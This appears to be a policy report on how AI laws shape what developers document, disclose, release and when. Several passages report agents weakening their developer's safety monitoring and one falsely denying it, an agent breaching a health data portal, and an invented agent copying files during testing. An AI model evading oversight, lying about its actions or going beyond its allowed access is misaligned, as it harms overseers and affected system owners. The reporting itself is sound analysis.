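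The review also concludes that expected regulation can change companies before anyone enforces it. Staff cite coming rules, such as the EU AI Act, to win money and support from managers. Companies then write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set up review bodies. Customers' demands and companies' concern for their reputation also contributed to the growth in documentation, and the review does not measure how much of it comes from expected rules. Those rules probably led companies to add the people and policies that produce documents.

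More documentation does not always provide better evidence. Some interviewees feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Deng and colleagues compare this to US anti-discrimination law, where courts came to treat personnel procedures as proof of diligence even when little had changed in practice. A developer could likewise write a polished summary of a test and let the transcripts expire.

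This research is weakest on frontier developers. Most of the studies rely on interviews with practitioners, few involved observing people at work, and most concern older kinds of AI. The review calls for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but acknowledges that access is hard to get.

Outsiders know more about how long developers keep customers' chats than how long they keep safety tests, partly because privacy law requires companies to tell users about chat retention. No US law requires them to publish a retention schedule for test transcripts, agent logs or staff messages. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer recently shortened a deletion timer, what its lawyers advised, or whether its safety team now raises concerns by phone instead of in writing. Lawsuits and former employees reveal some of this, but mostly years later and about companies already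 in trouble. For example, the emails about Anthropic's pirated books were written in 2021 and 2022 and became public in 2025.

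## What do AI developers disclose, and what do they hold back?

The emails about Anthropic's pirated books came out because authors sued. Without a lawsuit, the public learns about training data mainly from the little that developers choose to publish. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has scored developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. It uses 100 questions, such as whether a company names its five main sources of licensed data.

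*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, published in December, scored 13 companies on transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

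The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates the change in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used new and stricter questions than the previous edition, and four of its 13 companies were newcomers with low scores. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49. But some of the largest developers fell steeply, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Anthropic fell from 51 to 46.

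Some companies became less open, though a company can also lose points just because the questions became stricter. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The scores do not show why developers disclose or withhold information. Copyright suits and competition both give developers reasons to say little about data. Customers seem to encourage disclosure. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others on the questions about data, labour and computing power, probably because business customers ask where the data came from before they sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain nothing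 from a very high one.

### California asks about old training data

California tried to compel disclosure with AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected and first used them. The law has no revenue or computing-power threshold, so it also covers a small company that substantially retrains someone else's model.

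The law covers systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022, four years before it took effect. It requires a developer to describe in 2026 what it did in 2021, when it had no duty to keep notes. It is not retroactive in the strict sense, because it does not penalise anyone for how they trained a model in 2021. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that developers might have to compile the documentation after the fact.

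OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in fewer than 300 words. OpenAI lists its sources as public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (generated by AI models). It describes the size as "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words) and says some of the data may be under copyright. It dates its first use of the datasets to 2021. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so that date presumably refers only to systems the law covers.

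Anthropic also posted a summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' filings as broad, without the dataset details that companies regard as competitively sensitive. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on these two, because many had been waiting to see what the largest companies would do.

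AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the basis for the San Francisco suit against five AI companies. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. For a company with millions of users, the total would depend on how a court counted violations, as it did in the case over White Castle's fingerprint scans.

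### xAI's lawsuit

xAI posted a summary of its own and also sued California. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without payment. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

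Whether California's disclosure law survives depends largely on what kind of speech a data summary is. If it is political or artistic, the state has to meet a test that few laws pass. If it is commercial, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that directly serves it without going further than necessary. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial because they help customers choose between products. For example, a customer may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of the order, shows that he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since such general summaries might prove to be of little use to consumers.

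The vaguer the summaries, the easier it is for California to argue that they expose no trade secrets, but the harder it is to argue that they help anyone. Demanding more detail would strengthen the second argument and weaken the first. At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

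The law's reach back to 2022 matters most for the trade-secret claim. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq argues that this retroactivity strengthens xAI's case, because developers had no notice of the duty when they invested. Two older cases point in different directions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing pesticide safety data Monsanto had given the government could be a taking only if the data was submitted in the years when a statute promised secrecy. Monsanto could not assume secrecy in the years before. California never promised AI developers secrecy either, but Monsanto gave the government its data in exchange for permission to sell, while xAI gave California nothing. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette makers' ingredient lists for each brand. xAI's position would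 be similar if California demanded a list of datasets and their proportions, but the comparison is weak if California requires only the level of detail in OpenAI's summary.

### The European template

The EU requires more disclosure. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content under the AI Act, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have to give size ranges for text, images, audio and video, name large public datasets, and describe their web crawlers and their use of customers' data. Large companies also have to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by volume of content.

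Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that they may leave gaps in their disclosures where information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to provide, but must state and justify each gap. A developer that kept poor records of a 2023 model therefore has less to reveal than one that kept good records. The allowance doesn't cover newer models, so developers cannot use it to disclose less about them.

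Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that the summary for a new model is due when the model goes on the market. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is labelled "v1" and dated 30 July 2026. If that was the first version, as the label suggests, OpenAI published it more than seven months late and three days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. Its summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July. After enforcement began, OpenAI was on time with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is dated 2 September, the day before that model's release. OpenAI does not explain the timing in these documents, but it seems to have responded more to enforcement than to the duty itself.

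The two full summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are several times longer than the Californian one, but still general. The only dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Where it asks whether OpenAI has signed commercial licences with rights holders, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no and describes "broad partnerships". That answer is consistent with its defence in the copyright cases, where publishers argue that a market for licences exists, but nothing in the summaries shows that lawyers chose the wording for that reason.

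OpenAI says the crawled material for GPT-5.2 was collected from about 2018 to August 2025, and the material for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the oldest Astra material must come from someone else's crawl, but a reader cannot tell whose.

The AI Office can demand corrections. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints. Enforcement may therefore depend more on publishers noticing missing domain names than on inspections.

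### When a developer must report an incident

Developers publish much more about safety than about data, and the frontier laws now set a minimum. In the three US states, a large developer that releases a new frontier model has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the part that outside evaluators played. The laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents, which METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, has compared:

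| Rules | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
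| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The states' short deadlines cover few events. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, if someone is hurt as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

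In the invented case from the first section, the agent that copied files during testing hurt nobody and caused no great damage, so its developer would probably not have to report the incident in any of the three states. The same might be true if the agent did this to a customer in 2028. The EU Code is broader, since it covers serious breaches that injure no one.

Much of what developers report goes only to officials. Every three months, large developers must send California, and from 2027 Illinois, a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Illinois will receive the summaries confidentially and will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, starting in 2029.

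From 2028, outsiders will learn more from the yearly Illinois audit about where developers depart from their safety frameworks. The auditor, whose pay cannot depend on the result, states whether the developer has substantially complied and lists any material departures from its framework, with the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Information can also come from employees. California and Illinois protect staff who report certain dangers or violations, but New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*. METR points out that one Illinois provision does not specify who must receive the report, so it may even protect an employee who goes to the press.

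### When a promise becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own published safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a consumer protection case for deception. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its policy. New York and Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made in good faith. Private citizens cannot sue under these laws, though an injured customer could show a jury that the company had ignored its own policy.

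The fines are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. A more important limit is that the states prescribe which topics a framework must cover but let developers decide how strong their commitments are. A company therefore runs less legal risk by promising to "consider" delaying a release than by promising to delay one. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

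Two developers have revised their policies enough to show which way the wording has changed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and a third version in February 2026. OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a revised version in April 2025.

| Policy | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stopping | Pause scaling if safety measures fall behind | Delay if it leads the race and judges the catastrophic risk significant | Looser |
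| Anthropic | Reporting | Publish assessments as models reach thresholds | Publish a risk report every three to six months, sometimes with outside review | Firmer |
| OpenAI | Competitors | No exception for rivals' conduct | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| OpenAI | Risks tracked | Includes persuasion | Leaves persuasion to other policies | Looser |
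| OpenAI | Evidence | A scorecard of risk levels | Adds internal reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Firmer |

Both companies promised more documentation but kept more freedom to go ahead. OpenAI can use its exception only if it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly announces the adjustment, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. It had hoped its policy would encourage other companies and governments to adopt similar rules, but governments had moved slowly in a political climate hostile to regulation. The science of measuring dangerous capabilities was also less clear than it had expected, so a model could approach a threshold without anyone being able to prove that it had crossed it. And one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security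 against the most capable states. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going.

None of these reasons concerns SB 53, which had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and OpenAI had loosened its wording before the law passed. So the revisions are poor evidence that fear of enforcement makes developers promise less. Both companies do now have a separate document written for regulators. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, designed to fit the three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Separate documents allow a company to keep its enforceable promises modest and make more ambitious ones elsewhere,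 though a state attorney general might argue that the ambitious ones are enforceable too.

An early dispute shows that the wording of safety frameworks now matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehaviour by any such model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

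### Publishing bad news

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. Four days later, *ABC News* reported, it described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

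If an OpenAI agent damages someone's systems in 2027, the owner could use the cases OpenAI disclosed as strong evidence in a lawsuit. They show that the company knew its agents exceeded their instructions and kept selling them without fully understanding why they did so. OpenAI's lawyers could use the same disclosure to show that its monitoring caught the behaviour and that it warned customers.

OpenAI was slower to notify one of the victims. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules on AI.

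The US state laws would probably not have prevented the delay, because a breach with minor effects is much less serious than what they define as a critical safety incident. If an agent breached a health portal in an EU country, the Code's five-day deadline might well apply. But deadlines generally start when the developer finds out, so a company that is slow to read its agents' logs can tell a victim months after the breach and still meet the deadline.

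METR's review of Anthropic, published on 20 October 2026, gives some indication of what companies leave out. Anthropic had concluded in a risk report that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

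Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the published report. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers can have good reasons for redactions, such as not teaching attackers how to avoid the monitoring, and METR's review does not prove that Anthropic left these examples out to protect itself. Anthropic also took a legal risk by showing them to outsiders, because a future plaintiff can now learn that they exist and request them in discovery.

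### Is candour penalised in court?

VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies' public warnings to backfire in court. They imagine a lawyer telling a jury that the chief executives called AI dangerous, said it was moving too fast, and then sold it to the jurors' children. US rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been careless, but many courts do not extend that protection to the company's report on what went wrong. So if OpenAI patches an agent after an accident, the patch generally can't be used to prove carelessness, but OpenAI's published explanation may be.

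A warning is more damaging in court when it describes a specific risk. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly is almost no help to a jury deciding whether a particular agent was likely to copy a hospital's files, and a judge might exclude it as unfairly prejudicial. OpenAI's account of agents weakening their own monitoring is much more relevant. Customers can also act on a specific account, for example by limiting an agent's permissions, which they can't do with a general prediction of disaster.

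The damage also depends on what plaintiffs would find anyway. Suppose two developers take the same precautions, and an agent from each causes the same accident. One had warned the public and the other had not. The chances in this example are invented:

- The developer that warned has a 90% chance that the jury finds the danger foreseeable and a 50% chance that it finds the precautions too weak. It loses 45% of the time.
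- If the silent developer's internal records never come out, the jury finds the danger foreseeable only 60% of the time. It loses 30% of the time.
- If its records do come out, the danger looks just as foreseeable as for its rival, and the silence looks like concealment, which raises the chance of a finding of carelessness to 60%. It loses 54% of the time.

In this example, staying silent leaves the developer better off only if the records stay hidden in more than three cases out of eight. Those odds are optimistic for a large developer facing discovery, though more realistic for one that wrote nothing down. The calculation also leaves out punitive damages, which concealment makes more likely. VandeHei and Allen's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about what companies will stop recording than as a prediction about what they will stop publishing.

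Hospitals offer some evidence from real lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters per month. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but disclosure at least did not lead to a surge in lawsuits. However, the hospitals combined disclosure with compensation, and no AI developer has announced a similar scheme.

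Plaintiffs already use AI companies' warnings, as in the San Francisco suit, but they also sued Meta and SpaceX's AI business, which have warned less than Anthropic has. Large developers have not obviously stopped speaking publicly about risks and incidents. OpenAI published most of its incident accounts while it was defending several suits over harm from ChatGPT. No jury has yet decided whether an AI developer's warnings count for or against it.

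### What investors must be told

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks of its business in a registration statement, such as the one in which Anthropic warned about the insurance industry. If the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that liability is a powerful check because regulators can stop an offering that hides a serious risk, and investors will not fund the product if the company admits the risk. Her claim about investors is doubtful, since they have put huge sums into companies whose leaders have been predicting catastrophe for years. The judgment-proof problem also applies to investors, who lose at most what they paid.

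Accounting rules treat possible future laws differently from liability for past conduct. A company has to record a loss from past conduct when the loss is probable and can be estimated, and has to disclose one that is reasonably possible. If nobody has made a claim yet, it generally has to disclose the matter only if a claim is probable and a loss is reasonably possible. A pending copyright suit therefore belongs in the accounts, while a retroactive liability law that Congress might pass in 2028 would appear only in the company's written description of its risks, if at all.

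Those descriptions can create liability too. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest", and the company kept quiet until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the fault that October. Meanwhile its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit proceed, partly because the company had presented as hypothetical a risk that had already come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI company could face the same claim if it told investors that its agents "could" break into other people's systems when it knew that they already had.

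## What do AI developers avoid or postpone?

A developer can also limit the legal obligations and liability it may later face by changing what it releases, where and when. Many AI laws treat products that reached the market before a cut-off date differently from later ones. Some apply only in one place, or only above a certain size.

### Hurrying and waiting

Suppose a new liability rule starts on 9 December, and a developer expects to save €30 million in claims by releasing its agent before then. Releasing early leaves less time for testing, so the agent has more faults. If each week of lost testing costs €5 million, the developer will bring the release forward by up to six weeks, so an agent due on 20 December comes out early but one due in March does not. If many developers reason this way, releases increase just before the cut-off date and fall for six weeks after it.

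Unclear rules give developers a reason to delay a launch. Suppose a product would earn €1.5 million a month in the EU, and official guidance is four months away. There is a 40% chance that the guidance will force a redesign, which would cost €5 million before launch and €25 million after it. Waiting saves an average of €8 million in redesign costs and gives up €6 million in revenue, so the company waits. If the product earned €5 million a month, the company would launch at once.

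Companies benefited from waiting to comply with the EU's rules on high-risk AI, such as hiring tools. The rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days before, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that had paid to comply on time spent the money at least sixteen months earlier than they needed to.

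Guesses about delay can also be wrong. In 2025, late guidance led to speculation that the EU would postpone its duties for general-purpose models as well (Skadden, 2025). The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, and the duties began on schedule fifteen days later.

### Europe's cut-off dates

The EU now has several cut-off dates for AI, and they protect older products to different degrees:

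| Rules | Products with an exemption or extra time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | The date 2 August 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems on the market before the duties start | A significant change to the system |
| AI Act, banned practices | None | Does not apply |
| Product Liability Directive | Products on the market by 9 December 2026 | A substantial modification |

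High-risk systems sold before a cut-off date are exempt from the rules. ITM (2025), a German institute for information law, gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but the Commission's proposal to postpone the rules moved it to the new start dates. A company can therefore sell a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay exempt until it significantly changes the tool. If public authorities use the tool, the exemption expires by the end of 2030.

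Developers of general-purpose models get only extra time. Training is the difficult part, because a developer cannot change how it trained a 2023 model. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the Commission does not expect developers to retrain a legacy model or make it "unlearn" data where that is impossible, or where information about the data is missing or would take disproportionate effort to find. Developers must justify any gaps, as they must in the public training summaries.

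A developer might keep the extra time by continuing to train its old model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), and later training by the same developer normally counts as part of the same model. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Act is unclear about what happens when someone modifies a legacy model after the cut-off date. A developer that heavily retrained a 2024 model in 2026 could argue that it has until August 2027 to comply, but it might lose.

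The Product Liability Directive starts to apply in four days. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI that runs on the developer's servers, and imposes strict liability for defects. A court can also presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damage to property, or loss of data they do not use for work. In the invented case from the first section, the business customer whose systems the agent damaged could not claim, but a family whose photos the agent erased could. The developer plans to release the agent in January 2027. If it instead released the agent in the EU by 9 December 2026, the family would probably have to rely on the 1985 law.

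That protection may not last long. When a software update substantially modifies a product, the directive's preamble treats the modified version as a new product from the date of the update. Because developers update hosted agents every few weeks, an early release might gain them only a few months. An agent that nobody updates stays under the old law, so developers who want the exemption have some reason not to update old agents. The directive does make developers liable for failing to supply safety updates, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

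The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove fault, but it abandoned the plan in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Any company that changed its practices in expectation of the directive prepared for a law that was never adopted.

### Did developers hurry?

Developers do not seem to have rushed to release models before the EU's cut-off of 2 August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the day before. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, the same day OpenAI released two open-weight models, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5 was OpenAI's most important release of the year, and the company would probably have found a way to launch it a week earlier if it had placed much value on the two extra years to comply.

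Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models in the weeks before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Competition explains this timing at least as well as the law does, since newspapers reported that OpenAI's chief executive had declared a "code red" over Google's progress. The three companies also had little to gain from releasing before the law took effect, because they already published safety reports with their major models, which is most of what SB 53 requires at release.

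A few release dates prove little. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year at random times. An average thirty-day period would contain about 2.5 releases, and roughly one period in ten would contain five or more. So even twice the usual number of releases before a cut-off date could easily be due to chance.

Outsiders also see only a model's release date, and they would need to know the developer's original planned date. Internal schedules would show this, especially if a launch moved after a lawyer's memo about the cut-off date. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and nearly all face the same dates, so researchers cannot compare them as they compared North Carolina's forest plots.

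### Products kept out of Europe

Withheld products are easier to study than hurried ones, because companies usually have to explain them to disappointed customers. Several AI products reached the EU late or never:

| Product | Kept out of the EU | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | May to July 2023 | Expansion in line with local regulations |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
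| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 to February 2025 | No specific law |
| Meta's AI assistant | Until March 2025 | The Irish privacy regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From July 2024 | The "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act. Meta told the news site Axios in 2024 that its difficulty with the Llama models was how to train on Europeans' data under privacy law. In most of these cases, companies were unsure how existing law applies to AI, as with the products Sony and Google kept out of Illinois.

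Comparing launches across devices and countries can test a company's stated reason for a delay. Apple said it was holding back Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU because the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to competitors in ways that endangered privacy. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple let EU customers use Apple Intelligence on Macs in 2024. That December, it also launched the features on iPhones in Britain, which has privacy law much like the EU's but is outside the Digital Markets Act. Both facts fit Apple's explanation, but they also fit that of Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, who took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. Both explanations imply that the law influenced the launch.

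The same comparison is less helpful with Sora, because OpenAI kept it out of Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU. Concern about the EU's AI Act alone would not explain why OpenAI excluded those two countries.

A developer can also formally exclude the EU when it distributes a model. If the exclusion is clear and another company nevertheless builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the provider, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Meta's licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 give EU companies no rights to the models that process images, but let Europeans use other companies' products built on those models. That exclusion is probably too narrow to shift Meta's duties to another company.

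In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI refused the chapter on copyright, which it called overreach. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tell companies that have not signed to report how they intend to comply with the Act. By refusing, Meta avoided making a set of detailed written promises but gave up some leniency. The Commission had promised in its *General FAQ* that until August 2026 the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

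### Staying below the size limits

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings the strictest duties. The threshold in the US state laws is 10^26. A developer can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's design, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. About 3,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for ninety days at 35% of their top speed reach 10^25, and about 37,000 reach 10^26.

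Regulatory thresholds change behaviour outside AI. French companies take on many extra duties when they hire their fiftieth employee, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many companies with 49 employees.

There is no comparable evidence for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, two months before the EU's duties began. It estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and attributed this to better returns from further training a smaller model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, but US export controls on chips gave it a strong reason to use less computing power.

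Developers have little to gain from stopping just short of a limit, for several reasons:

- In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. As Kierans and colleagues set out, the criteria include the model's autonomy and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.
- In the EU, a developer above the limit can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, though they apply in the meantime.
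- In the US states, one model above the limit is enough to bring a developer under the law, so keeping the next one small does not take it out again.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could use 1.9 × 10^25 to modify the model without becoming its provider. That is nearly twice the amount that creates the presumption of systemic risk for a new model. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission says it will look at each case individually.

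### What managers say they would do

One experiment measured the effect of expected AI rules directly. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed US managers and varied what each of them read about the law. The detailed figures come from the working version by Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*

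In August 2019 they collected 2,610 responses online and kept 1,245, from managers at businesses with at least fifty employees in health care, transport or retail. A computer randomly assigned the managers to five groups of about 250. Everyone read that AI was spreading through business. The control group then read that executives would need to think about matters such as bias, safety and privacy. The other groups read instead about one of the following:

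- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made companies report on their AI systems
- the plans of their own industry's federal regulator
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's new privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the coming year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. They also rated how important AI safety was to them.

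| Topic | Change in planned uses of AI | Change in concern for safety |
|---|---|---|
| The bill in Congress | −0.55 (16%) | +0.24 |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 (11%) | +0.30 |
| Existing law | −0.62 (18%) | +0.25 |
| California's privacy law | −0.44 (13%) | +0.19 |

The last column is in standard deviations of the underlying opinion, so the shifts are modest. All the results are statistically significant except the drop in planned uses among managers who read about their industry's regulator.

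Managers cut their plans by a sixth after reading in the survey that the bill would take effect in 2020, but Congress never passed it. A reminder of laws that already applied to them had at least as large an effect. Lee and colleagues think the managers had not had existing law in mind and were unsure how it applied to AI. If so, news of a lawsuit may affect companies about as much as news of a bill.

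Reading about the bill cut managers' planned uses of AI by about 19% at companies with revenue below $10 million and by a statistically insignificant 11% at larger companies. Managers who read about the bill did not plan to spend less on AI overall, but they moved about three percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly out of staff training and software purchases.

The survey measured intentions, as Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges. The managers spent about seven minutes on it, three years before ChatGPT, and most of them would have been buying AI rather than building it. Their answers are good evidence that expected rules can raise concern for safety and discourage use at the same time, but weak evidence about frontier developers, whose lawyers regularly remind them of the law.

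### Systems that never appeared

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They drew cases from a public database of AI incidents and from a survey of practitioners. Of 2,109 database entries, 91 involved a system that someone had abandoned, in 85% of cases after it was already in use. The survey gave them twelve abandoned projects and five that practitioners thought their employers should have abandoned. A case could have several reasons:

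| Reason | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest | 45 | 8 |
| Law or regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Technical difficulties | 23 | 14 |
| Company priorities and politics | 10 | 9 |
| Money, staff or computing power | 4 | 9 |

Legal concerns contributed to about 40% of the public cases but only one of the private ones. This would make sense if the law mostly stops systems after they cause trouble, while technical problems and costs stop them earlier. One team, for example, gave up building its own language model because it lacked data and computing power and found it easier to buy one.

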